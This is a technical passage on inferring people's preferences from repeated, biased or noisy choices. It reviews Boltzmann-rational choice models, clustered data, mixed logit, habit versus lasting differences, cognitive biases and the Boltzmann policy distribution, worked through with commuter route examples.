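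Most data sets fall somewhere between full independence and perfect repetition. The standard formula for clustered samples estimates the equivalent number of independent choices by dividing the total number of choices by 1 + (T − 1)ρ, where T is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. With twenty choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 trips are equivalent to about 417 independent ones (own calculation).

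According to the manual for Stata, a widely used statistics package, users can run its ordinary choice commands on repeated choices if they also select a suitable method for the standard errors, such as one that groups the observations by person. This corrects the estimated uncertainty but does not change the estimated coefficients.

The estimate can also be badly wrong for every individual. Suppose 50 commuters always take road A and 50 always take road B. The pooled log-odds are zero, so the analyst infers that the roads are equally good. This is correct if the commuters are indifferent and each has stuck with the first road she tried, but it is wrong about all of them if half prefer A by 3 units of reward and half prefer B by 3. In that second case, if the city closed road B because of this estimate, each commuter who prefers B would lose 3 units a day. By fitting each person separately,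 the analyst would identify everyone's preferred road in the second case, but would infer strong preferences in the first case for people who have none. The two groups would produce almost the same record, so the analyst needs other grounds for choosing between pooled and separate estimates.

### How pooling shrinks the estimate

A mixture of lasting differences and daily noise has a subtler effect, which *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) explains for logit models, the statistical family that includes the Boltzmann rule. The size of an estimated coefficient depends on the size of the errors, as Swait and Louviere warned. If the analyst leaves out a factor that influences the choices, its variation becomes part of the error, even if the factor is unrelated to everything else in the model. This makes the errors larger and shrinks the remaining coefficients.

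With a person's own daily noise at β = 1, and a lasting difference h that varies between people with variance τ², the shrinkage factor for the reward gap is

λ = 1 / √(1 + τ²/3.29),

where 3.29, or π²/3, is the variance of the logistic noise. If τ = 2, λ is about 0.67. An analyst who pools the commuters and uses the correct β̂ of 1 infers a gap of roughly 0.67 when the true average gap is 1 (own calculation from Cramer's formula). To this analyst, people who are moderately careful but disagree with one another look like people who agree but are careless.

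The formula is approximate because the combined error does not exactly follow a logistic distribution. Cramer checked it on simulated samples of 3,000 observations, in which two influences on the choice and a random error all had equal variance. The formula predicts that leaving out one influence shrinks the coefficient on the other from 1 to about 0.70, and the average over 100 repetitions was 0.664. When Cramer gave the omitted influence other distributions, the averages ranged from 0.606 to 0.695.

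The pooled model is still useful for some purposes. The shrinkage, like a wrong β̂, leaves the ratios between coefficients unchanged. In the simulation, the average effect of the remaining influence on the probability of the outcome also stayed at 0.129, whether or not the model included the other influence. A city can therefore use the pooled model to get a good estimate of how many more drivers will use a road if it becomes slightly faster.

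The direction of the error depends on how the analyst groups the data. Treating one person's repeated trips as independent makes her preference for her usual road look stronger than it is, while pooling people with different habits makes the preference they share look weaker than it is. If the analyst uses the same β̂ for both kinds of estimate, adjusting it to correct one error makes the other worse.

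Cramer's results also require the omitted factor to be independent of the included ones. This condition fails when the analyst includes yesterday's choice to account for habit, because an omitted lasting difference between people influences both yesterday's choice and today's.

### Models with lasting differences

Economists have handled repeated choices for decades by splitting the error into two parts. The lecture slides *Discrete Panel Data* write it as a term that is specific to the individual and persists over time, plus a term that is independent across periods. The analyst can estimate the lasting term separately for each person (a fixed effect) or assume that it follows some distribution across people (a random effect). Fixed effects work poorly for people who never vary their choice. If somebody always takes the same road, the estimate of her lasting term is infinite, and her choices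 can't be used to estimate how she weighs time against tolls.

A more general version lets people differ in how much they care about every feature of the options. Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, used a model of this kind to study households buying appliances under programmes that offered rebates or loans for efficient ones. Each household has its own vector of weights w, which it keeps for all its choices. Across households, w follows a distribution g(w). The probability of a household's whole sequence of choices is

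P(y₁, …, y_T) = ∫ P(y₁ | w) × … × P(y_T | w) g(w) dw.

Each factor inside the integral is an ordinary Boltzmann probability, so the choices are independent given w. The analyst doesn't know w, and averaging over it makes the choices dependent. The probability of the next choice is still the probability of the extended sequence divided by the probability of the sequence so far, but the earlier factors no longer cancel.

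Suppose half the commuters prefer road A by 3, half prefer road B by 3, and β = 1. Before seeing any trips, the analyst gives a new commuter a 50% chance of taking road A. After she takes it once, the chance that she belongs to the group that prefers A is 95%, and the predicted probability that she takes it again is 91% (own calculation). A pooled Boltzmann model would still predict 50%, no matter how many times she had taken road A.

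Revelt and Train (1999) later measured how quickly a person's choices reveal her weights in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*. They simulated groups of 300 customers choosing among three alternatives. Two of the weights varied between customers, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average absolute difference between a customer's true weight and the estimate.

| Choices observed per customer | Average error |
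|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

The returns diminish quickly. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers gave the procedure the true distribution of weights in the population. They also tried the method on real survey data, in which residential customers each made 8 to 12 choices between hypothetical electricity suppliers. They held back each customer's last choice and predicted it from the earlier ones. These predictions were far more accurate than predictions based only on the population.

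This solution is convincing for predicting behaviour, but it leaves a problem for reward inference because the model treats every lasting difference as a difference in taste. If a commuter puts a large weight on avoiding the motorway because of a misjudgement in her first week, the model will predict her next trip very well but represent the misjudgement as a preference. Revelt and Train cite a theorem that a mixed logit with a suitable distribution of weights can approximate any choice model arbitrarily closely, so a good fit is weak evidence that the weights reflect tastes.

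### Habit or lasting difference?

In the models above, a person's choices don't change her. With a real habit, each trip along the river may make the next one more likely. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this true state dependence, meaning that someone who had an experience behaves differently from an otherwise identical person who didn't. Lasting differences between people can produce the same pattern in the data without any such effect, because people who took the river road yesterday are more likely to be ones who always take it. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence.

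He explains the possibilities with people who each repeatedly draw a ball from their own urn, where a red ball means the event occurs.

1. Everyone has the same urn and puts the ball back each time. Past draws are uninformative. Heckman identifies this scheme with McFadden's model of choice, which is the Boltzmann rule.
2. People have urns with different mixtures, which never change. Past draws reveal which urn a person has.
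3. Everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. Past draws change the future ones.
4. Everyone starts with the same urn, and after each draw some balls are replaced at random, whatever the outcome. Past draws are informative, but less so as they recede.

A fixed misjudgement corresponds to the second scheme, a habit that strengthens with use to the third, and a misjudgement that slowly drifts to the fourth.

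The second and third schemes can be impossible to tell apart. In a small change to Heckman's third scheme, suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw adds another ball of the colour she drew. After four red balls in a row, the chance of a fifth is 5/6. Suppose instead that the urns never change, but every proportion of red balls between 0 and 1 is equally common in the population. The chance of a fifth red ball after four is again 5/6. The two processes give every possible sequence the same probability, so an analyst couldn't distinguish them with any number of people or draws (own calculation, from a standard result about urns).

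Progress therefore requires further assumptions or outside influences that vary. Heckman used both to study the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, recent work made current work more likely even after he allowed for lasting differences between women. Among women aged 30 to 44, he found no such effect. In both groups, a model that ignored lasting differences greatly overstated the effect of recent work. It also predicted too much movement in and out of employment and too few women who always or never worked. The unmeasured differences faded over time, as in the fourth urn scheme, so giving each woman a permanent term wasn't enough either.

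Adding the previous choice to a model may not make up for leaving out the lasting differences. When Heckman tried this for the older women, the simulated work histories fitted worse than those from a model with neither.

Economists have since studied the problem in detail, using checkout scanner records of what the same households buy over years. Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, lists three sources of brand loyalty: permanent differences in taste, temporary tastes that last for several purchases, and true state dependence. His basic model represents permanent tastes with a lasting term for each household and brand, temporary tastes with an error that carries over from one week to the next, and state dependence with a bonus for the brand bought last time.

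An analyst could make yesterday's road part of the state and add a similar bonus to the commuter's reward function. This would formally preserve the Boltzmann rule, since past actions would matter only through the current state. But it would treat her habit as a preference for repetition. That may be right if she values not having to think about her route, and wrong if she would be glad to hear of a better one.

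Keane explains that to test for state dependence, the analyst needs something that affects today's choice only through an earlier choice. A past price is a natural candidate. Suppose the city charges a toll on the river road for one month. If commuters differ only in their lasting tastes or misjudgements, they should return to their old routes as soon as the toll ends. If choices create habits, some who switched to the motorway will stay there.

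Keane also describes ways this test can mislead. People may judge a price against what they are used to paying, so after a month at a high toll an ordinary one seems cheap. They may also take a high price as a sign of quality. In either case a past price affects today's choice directly, without any habit. A result that does show state dependence is also hard to interpret, because people learn from what they try. A commuter who moves to the motorway during the month of the toll may stay because she finds it better than she expected. If she returned to the river road, that would be evidence for her original preference, but if she stayed, she could have either formed a new habit or corrected an old misjudgement.

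Even perfectly separating habits from lasting differences wouldn't show the analyst which of those differences are mistakes. In the economic theory that Keane describes, the consumer knows her own utility, and her choice only looks random because the analyst knows less than she does. Psychological models treat part of the choice as genuinely random. Keane knows of no convincing way to decide between these views of short-lived errors. Choices alone can't identify lasting errors either, because h enters the formula in the same place as r. The analyst can separate h from r when r is known independently, as in the calibration tasks where Ghosal's team told people how many points each colour was worth. A participant who then keeps steering the long way round is making an error, even if she does so consistently.

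## Fitting the coefficient to systematically biased people

Suppose the commuter plans only a step or two ahead, or always expects the road to be clear. Her errors then tend to go in one direction, and usually no value of β describes her exactly. An analyst can still choose the β̂ that fits her behaviour best, which works well when the bias mainly makes her look careless but badly when it changes which option she prefers.

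### Biases as changes to the planning equation

A person who plans perfectly gives each state the value

V(s) = max E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where the maximum runs over her actions and E averages over the states that may follow. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people by changing one part of this equation at a time. Ghosal and colleagues took three of these biases for their own experiments:

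- Myopia lowers the discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less than they should.
- Extremal bias replaces r + γV(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′). At α = 1 the person cares only about the best single moment of a journey, and at α = 0 only about the next reward.
- Optimism distorts the probabilities. The person multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(ω(r + γV(s′))) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier than they are, and a negative ω gives pessimism.

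Chan's team also simulated several other biases, including loss aversion and an illusion of control, in which the person thinks the environment is less random than it is.

### When a bias looks like noise

Suppose a person applies the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β to biased values. If the true gap between two options is d and she sees a gap of d′, her log-odds are βd′. An unbiased person with coefficient β × d′/d would have the same log-odds. So when the rewards are known, a single fitted coefficient β̂ corrects the bias exactly if d′/d is the same positive number in all her choices (own derivation).

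Myopia sometimes meets this condition. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 and discounts by 0.5 per step when she should not discount at all. If the reward from every road arrives two steps after she chooses it, she perceives each difference in reward as a quarter of its true size, and β̂ = 0.25 fits her choices exactly. Now suppose the river road offers a view worth 1 immediately, while the motorway saves time worth 3 two steps later. The motorway is better by 2, but she values it at only 0.75 and takes the river road on 56% of days. The ratio d′/d is then negative, and an analyst who doesn't know the rewards infers that the river road is better by 0.25/β̂, which has the wrong sign for every positive β̂ (own calculation).

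With optimism, the ratio d′/d also depends on the stakes. Suppose one road is worth 2 when clear and 0 when jammed, with equal chances, and another is always worth 1.5. At ω = 1 the commuter thinks the first road has an 88% chance of being clear, values it at 1.76, and prefers it to the safe road. If the rewards were a tenth as large, she would put the chance at 55% and prefer the safe road, and d′/d would be 0.8 (own calculation). A coefficient fitted to her small decisions would therefore not fit her large ones.

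The rescaling argument for β̂ holds no matter how the person actually chose, so when the rewards can take any scale and the data are unlimited, changing β̂ cannot correct a bias. Fitting β̂ can help only when the data are limited, the prior has its own scale, or the size of the reward is restricted.

### A fixed coefficient against the true bias

Chan and colleagues measured how much an analyst loses by ignoring a bias. They mainly used 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The reward function had three unknown parameters, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The analyst saw up to 30 actions and updated exactly by Bayes' rule, using either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model with β̂ = 10.

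They scored the analyst by log loss, the average of −log of the probability the analyst finally gives to the true reward. An analyst who starts with 64 equally likely candidate rewards and learns nothing from the person's behaviour has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16. Using the Boltzmann model for a biased person could give a higher loss than this, in which case the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour. The loss differed much more between the correct model and the Boltzmann model than between one bias and another.

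In one of their examples, a myopic person moves through a 5×5 grid with holes to avoid and two rewarding squares. She walks to the reward at the bottom because she plans at most four steps ahead and the one at the top is further away. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better, although the person never compared the two.

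These results don't show how well a fitted coefficient would do, because Chan's team never fitted one. At β̂ = 10, the model gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 against an action that is worse by 1, so a single short-sighted step can almost rule out the true reward. At β̂ = 0, the analyst learns nothing and keeps the prior's log loss of 4.16, so the coefficient with the lowest log loss can't do worse than the prior (own calculation). However, an analyst can't compute the log loss without knowing the true reward, and the β̂ that best predicts choices may not be the one with the lowest log loss.

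In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but had the wrong value for its strength still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. The same was true when the analyst mistook a person who looked a fixed number of steps ahead for one with a low discount factor, or the reverse.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, provided the analyst has the right model. In one version of the grid, the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner goes to the far reward in both cases. A person who looks five steps ahead takes the near reward when it is worth 1, so the analyst can infer its value from her behaviour. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the log loss was 0.69 for a driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.38 for one who planned seven. Guessing uniformly among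 the four rewards would give a loss of log 4, or 1.39, so the analyst learned almost nothing from the second driver.

Lowering β̂ for a biased person keeps the analyst from reading too much into that person's mistakes, but it also treats the pattern in those mistakes as noise. With the right model, the analyst could have learned from that pattern.

### Fitting instead of assuming

Ghosal and colleagues fitted the coefficient using the same coloured grid and calibration procedure as in their unbiased simulations. Their simulated people had β = 1 but applied it to biased values. They compared the results with the default β̂ = 1, with the fitted β̂, and with an "oracle" that used the true model of the bias.

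For demonstrations, fitting lowered the regret of people with myopia or extremal bias, though the oracle often did much better. Fitting made no difference for optimists. As ω moved away from zero in either direction, regret rose for both the fitted and the default coefficient. In a simple driving simulator, fitting again helped with myopia and extremal bias.

The team also gave one simulated person both myopia and extremal bias, each at a strength of 0.5. Normalised regret, with standard errors, was as follows.

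| Model of the person | Regret |
|---|---|
| Default β̂ = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β̂ | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| True model of both biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting the coefficient removed about 80% of the regret that the true model would have removed, but the standard errors are large. If the runs were independent, regret under the default and fitted coefficients would differ by 1.8 standard errors, and the remaining difference between the fitted coefficient and the true model would be well within the noise (own calculation).

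These gains don't contradict the limit described above, because the experiments had only five answers per person and candidate rewards of fixed length. A myopic person sees smaller gaps than she should, so she behaves as if her β were below 1, and the default overestimates her rationality. Fitting corrects this overestimate. Guessing a lower value gave some of the same benefit. Changing the default for myopic people from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted value and the oracle, while raising it to 5 left it further behind.

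The benefit also depended on the type of feedback. When myopic people compared two trajectories, even the oracle could recover the reward only over a narrower range of discount factors, but fitting helped substantially within that range. For emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a person with wrong beliefs about the effects of her actions gives misleading demonstrations but can still compare two finished trajectories correctly. A robot that accounted for this could ask for comparisons, which would help more than adjusting β̂ for the demonstrations.

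### Two diagnostics and what they miss

To find out why fitting works for some biases, Ghosal and colleagues computed the biased person's whole policy, as if they had unlimited demonstrations. For each reward function θ, the fitted coefficient is then the β that minimises

KL(biased policy for θ ‖ soft-optimal policy for θ and β).

The first diagnostic is how much this fitted value varies between reward functions. If it varies little, a coefficient measured on a calibration reward should also suit the person's real reward. The variance was low for myopia and higher for optimism, which matches the results for regret.

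The second diagnostic holds the true reward fixed and measures the divergence between the biased policy and the soft-optimal policies for many other rewards. If even the smallest divergence is large, no Boltzmann-rational person behaves like the biased one, whatever she wants. The smallest divergence was large for extreme optimism and pessimism (strengths of ±40). For myopia, some rewards produced soft-optimal policies very close to the biased one.

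Neither diagnostic guarantees that the analyst will recover the true reward. For a very myopic person, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted coefficient hardly varied and the divergences were close to zero, yet fitting did worse than the oracle. For extremal bias, the variance was low at every strength of the bias, and fitting did worse than the oracle at the strengths where the variance was lowest.

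Ghosal and colleagues explain these failures by the spread of the divergences. In the bad cases, all the candidate rewards were about equally far from the biased policy, so the true one didn't stand out. A fitted coefficient close to zero could produce this pattern, because every reward function would then predict nearly random behaviour. The fitted values would barely differ, all the divergences would be small, and the behaviour couldn't be used to tell the candidates apart. This explanation seems plausible for someone with β = 1 who barely looks beyond the next tile.

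A wide spread isn't sufficient either, because a wrong reward can be the closest one. Suppose an analyst calibrates the myopic commuter on roads that all pay off after two steps, and correctly finds β̂ = 0.25. The analyst then watches her choose between the view and the time saving. Under the true reward, this model predicts that she takes the river road on 38% of days, but she takes it on 56%. The model would fit her choices exactly if the river road were better by 1 (own calculation), so the analyst infers the reverse of her true preference. Researchers can catch this error only by checking that the true reward has the smallest divergence, which requires a simulation or a task where they know the reward.

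### Small errors in discounting and beliefs

Myopia amounts to a wrong discount factor, and optimism amounts to wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that none of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities if the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward. At the time, they thought a small error would probably still give similar policies.

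Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however close the assumed discount factor is to the one the person uses, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one has no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1. The same is true of the assumed transition probabilities. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe it as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula it is an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would be a distance of 0.71 (own calculation).

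Small differences in discounting can matter a lot when large rewards cancel. Suppose a road gives the commuter a reward of 90 now and a penalty of 100 one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9 per step, the two cancel and she is indifferent. She would also be indifferent to a road with a penalty of 90 now and a reward of 100 one step later, or to a road with neither. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers from her indifference that the road is worth nothing in each case. But at 0.95 the first road is a loss of 5 and the second is a gain of 5, and the analyst can't tell from her choices which one she faces.

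The problem remains even if the two discount factors are closer together. If she discounts by 0.949, rewards fifty times as large produce the same loss of 5. In general, the error is the difference between the discount factors multiplied by the size of the rewards that cancel, and β does not appear in it (own calculation). These cancelling rewards are an example of potential shaping, which affects behaviour at every discount factor except the one that defines it.

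Wrong beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose a trip on the river road is worth 100 when the road is clear and −100 when it is jammed. If jams happen on half of all days, the average trip is worth zero. If the commuter believes they happen on 49% of days, she expects an average of 2 and chooses accordingly. An analyst who thinks her beliefs are accurate will infer that she likes the road (own calculation).

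*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies confirmation bias in people who use AI systems, explains that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with a different scale. An analyst who only observes their behavior therefore cannot distinguish the two.

The theorems describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, and both papers note that restricting the rewards might avoid it. If the analyst knows that no single reward is larger than 1, the loss in the discounting example can't exceed 0.05 (own calculation). Skalse and Abate say the difficulty is choosing a restriction that rules out the troublesome rewards without ruling out the true one.

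### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

They first show that for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there can be a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value. This holds even if each observed action is the one the person was most likely to take.

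The proof builds a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data set. When actions are continuous, a very narrow spike in the probability of steering at exactly 12.7 degrees hardly changes her overall policy, but it can completely change what observing 12.7 degrees implies about her reward. Hong and colleagues argue that such a person is unlikely to exist, because she would have to be biased at exactly the recorded actions and almost never take very similar ones.

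Their positive result excludes these spikes by assuming strong log-concavity: as a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least some amount c > 0. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states the person visits, and the KL divergence compares the two policies at the true reward.

This argument assumes unlimited data (own derivation). Under the assumed model, the average log-likelihood of the true reward is below the highest value any model could reach by exactly the KL divergence, so the inferred reward's average log-likelihood can be higher than the true reward's by at most that amount. If the log-likelihood also curves downwards by at least c, the true reward must be close to the inferred one. Because the bound is on the squared error, the analyst has to cut the divergence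 to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

The bound depends strongly on the rationality coefficient β̂. For a choice between two options, c is the smallest value of β̂²p(1 − p) over the gaps the analyst allows, where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If gaps can be as large as 2, then 2/c is about 19 at β̂ = 1 and about 1,800 at β̂ = 5 (own calculation). Assuming more careful choices therefore gives a much weaker guarantee, because the model then predicts nearly the same behaviour for almost all large gaps.

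The inferred preference can be wrong even when the bound is useful. For the myopic commuter with the view and the time saving, the KL divergence at β̂ = 1 is 0.57, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.3 in the inferred reward gap. The actual error is 2.25, which turns a true preference of 2 for the motorway into an inferred preference of 0.25 for the river road (own calculation).

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, it is at most

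2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this limit is 80. A model that assumes uniformly random choices among four actions can never have a divergence above log 4, or 1.39. For the limit to fall below 1, two discount factors near 0.95 would have to differ by less than about 0.0003 (own calculation). The formula shows that the divergence disappears as the discount factors converge, but it is too loose to guarantee a small divergence for a realistic model.

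This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no mistake about discounting is small enough to be safe, because the assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that a single set of parameters fits best. If potential shaping can change the reward without changing behaviour, the log-probabilities are flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward is rarely unique in practice, that Hong's team leaves log-concavity largely unexamined, and that ordinary squared distance is a poor measure of whether two rewards agree. These objections are convincing for reward functions with many free parameters, but less so when the analyst needs to estimate only one or two numbers.

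Hong's experiments are of this second kind. In the gridworlds, the only unknown is the value of a distant goal, and the person can instead stop at a nearer place worth 1. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a pad, the unknown is the pad's horizontal position. The researchers simulated people who were myopic, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, who misjudged the engine's power, or who were still learning. In every case, when the divergence was small, so was the reward error.

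Inferring rewards from people who are still learning also requires an assumption about their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that steady improvement towards optimal behaviour is not generally enough to recover a full reward function, because the learner may reveal too little about how she ranks the worse options. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward has a bound that depends on how often she visits each state. The paper adds that this assumption is demanding, because a learner would need to know the exact value of every action to err in the right proportions.

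### Tests with real people

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the analyst a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the weight on the human policy increased.

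This is encouraging, but an easy test of whether better models give better rewards. Each improved model contained a larger share of the right answer. A real improvement might instead fix one bias and leave another that had been partly cancelling it. Combining ten players into one policy also removes the lasting differences between them. The experiment did not fit β̂, so it doesn't show how much of the error a better coefficient alone would have removed.

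The seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting and found that it helped with demonstrations. But the controls made steering difficult, so many of the errors were probably closer to noise than to optimism or myopia, and a fitted coefficient handles noise better than it handles systematic biases.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives reasons to be careful about generalising from simulated feedback. Eight people rated trajectories in simulated control tasks. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Some participants also put only one trajectory in certain rating categories. The paper suggests that the ratings may reflect preferences that the environment's reward leaves out. They may also be errors, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

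*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β for the comparisons in which a cognitive bias is most likely to distort people's judgement. This is a sensible way to give suspect answers less influence. But if a bias affects nearly all the comparisons about some feature, the evidence about that feature will still support the wrong conclusion, only more weakly.

These tests are hard to run because the researcher has to know what the participants really want. Assigning them a goal, as Hong's and Ghosal's teams did, solves this problem but has the same limit as calibration, since people may err differently when they pursue their own goals. Asking participants what they want doesn't solve the problem because the same biases may affect their answers, as Chan and colleagues point out.

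## The Boltzmann policy distribution

Even with a fitted coefficient, the Boltzmann model treats a person's errors at different decisions as independent. In 2022 Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a model in which the person draws a whole policy once and then follows it. If that policy contains a mistake, the person repeats it whenever the same state recurs.

The model is called the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD). It gives each policy π the probability density

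p(π) ∝ p_base(π) × exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The exponential is the one in the Boltzmann rule, applied to policies instead of actions or trajectories. The other factor, the base distribution, describes how common each policy would be if the reward played no part.

Laidlaw and Dragan build the base distribution from an independent draw at every state. Each draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, with all its parameters equal to one number α. With two actions, and p for the probability of taking action A, the base density is proportional to

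p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(α−1).

At α = 1, every value of p is equally likely. Smaller values of α move the density towards 0 and 1, and larger values move it towards one half.

### What β and α control

The coefficient β controls how good the policy tends to be. At β = 0 only the base distribution matters, and as β grows the density concentrates on the policies with the highest return.

The parameter α controls how deterministic the policy is. With two actions and β = 0, 58% of policies take one action at least 95% of the time if α = 0.2, but only 10% do if α = 1 (own calculation). Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a situation in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a player has six possible actions. When α is small, nearly every policy settles on one of three actions and seldom mixes them. When α is large, policies tend to choose randomly among all six. The ordinary Boltzmann model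 instead assigns everybody the same six probabilities.

The BPD can therefore represent a person who consistently makes the same mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, an analyst can allow for frequent mistakes only by lowering β, which also makes the person's predicted choices more random.

The two roles are not completely separate, because a higher α also makes policies worse. As α approaches 0, every policy becomes deterministic, and in a single state the chance of settling on each action is exactly the Boltzmann probability. This is the earlier population of commuters who each draw one error per road and never reconsider. As α grows without limit, everyone chooses at random whatever the value of β (own derivation).

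In their main experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2 and a temperature 1/β of 0.1. They preferred the low α because it makes earlier actions more informative about later ones. The temperature was the highest they found that didn't bring the return close to zero.

### Learning a person's policy

Observed actions update the distribution by Bayes' rule. The density of each policy is multiplied by the probability that the policy would have produced the record:

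p(π | record) ∝ p(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T).

The predicted probability of the next action is the average of π(a | s) over this posterior, so past actions affect the prediction even when the reward is known. Past actions also affect predictions in Revelt and Train's mixed logit, but households in that model differ in what they want. Under the BPD, people with identical rewards can have different policies, so a lasting difference in behavior between two people can be due to a mistake.

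With the Dirichlet form, each observed action adds 1 to that action's parameter in that state and leaves the exponential factor unchanged. When the parameters start at 0.2, a single observation outweighs the base distribution.

Suppose the commuter chooses between roads A and B, and β times the difference in return is −2 against A. The starting density is proportional to

p^(−0.8) × (1 − p)^(−0.8) × exp(−2p).

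Its average is 0.20, which is the predicted probability that she takes A on the first day. If she does, the density is multiplied by p and the average rises to 0.71. The table also gives the predictions for other values of α (own calculation).

| Model | Before any trips | After one A | After four As |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BPD, α close to 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
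| BPD, α = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| BPD, α = 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| BPD, α = 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With α = 0.2 and no reward information, the three predictions would be 0.50, 0.86 and 0.95. The reward therefore affects the prediction a lot on the first day and hardly at all by the fifth. If she switches to B on the fifth day, the prediction for A on the sixth falls from 0.93 to 0.72 (own calculation).

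This is the second of Heckman's urn schemes. With α = 1 and β = 0, a habit that strengthens with use could produce exactly the same records, so a good fit of the BPD doesn't show that a person's policy was fixed from the start.

The model also gives an action from the first week the same weight as one from yesterday. This is reasonable over a short task, and researchers still assume it. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) treats a human partner's policy as hidden but fixed during an episode. The assumption is doubtful over months of commuting, because people try other roads and learn from them.

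### From policies back to rewards

Laidlaw and Dragan studied prediction and collaboration with known rewards. They expect that a model that predicts people better will also improve reward inference, but they left testing this to future work.

The general formula for such an inference is older than the BPD. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function r, a distribution over policies. The posterior is then

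P(r | record) ∝ P(r) × ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T) p(π | r) dπ.

Their own algorithms used softmax policies with an unknown β. The BPD becomes a method of reward inference when it replaces p(π | r).

The constant that makes the BPD's density integrate to 1 depends on the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan could ignore it when fitting their approximation because their reward was fixed, but an analyst who compares reward functions has to include it. In the two-road example, if the analyst left it out, adding 1 to the return from each road would make any record look exp(β) times more probable, even though it wouldn't affect the choice between the roads (own derivation).

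### The scale is still undetermined

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies every policy's expected return by c. The BPD depends on the reward only through β J(π), so an analyst who assumes β̂ can reproduce the distribution of policies using rewards β/β̂ times the true ones, just as under the Boltzmann rule. Potential shaping still doesn't change the distribution, because from a fixed starting state it adds the same constant to every policy's return (own derivation).

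Knowing α doesn't help fix the scale of the rewards, because α has no units. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) fixes the scale by convention, requiring the rewards of all states to add up to 1. This clearly separates the reward function from the coefficient.

A wrong value of α causes larger errors than a wrong β̂. Suppose many commuters each draw a policy with α = 0.2 and β = 1. They face two pairs of roads, and the true returns differ by 2 in the first pair and by 10 in the second. An analyst sees one trip per commuter for each pair. About 80% take the better road of the first pair and 98% the better road of the second. The table shows what the analyst infers with β̂ = 1 (own calculation).

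| Assumed model | First gap | Second gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPD, α = 0.2 (correct) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| BPD, α = 1 | 4.7 | 45 | 9.5 |
| Boltzmann model | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The ratios in the last two rows are wrong, and changing the units cannot correct them. Data on several trips per commuter would reveal the error, because each value of α predicts a different degree of consistency across trips.

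### Repetition soon stops counting as evidence

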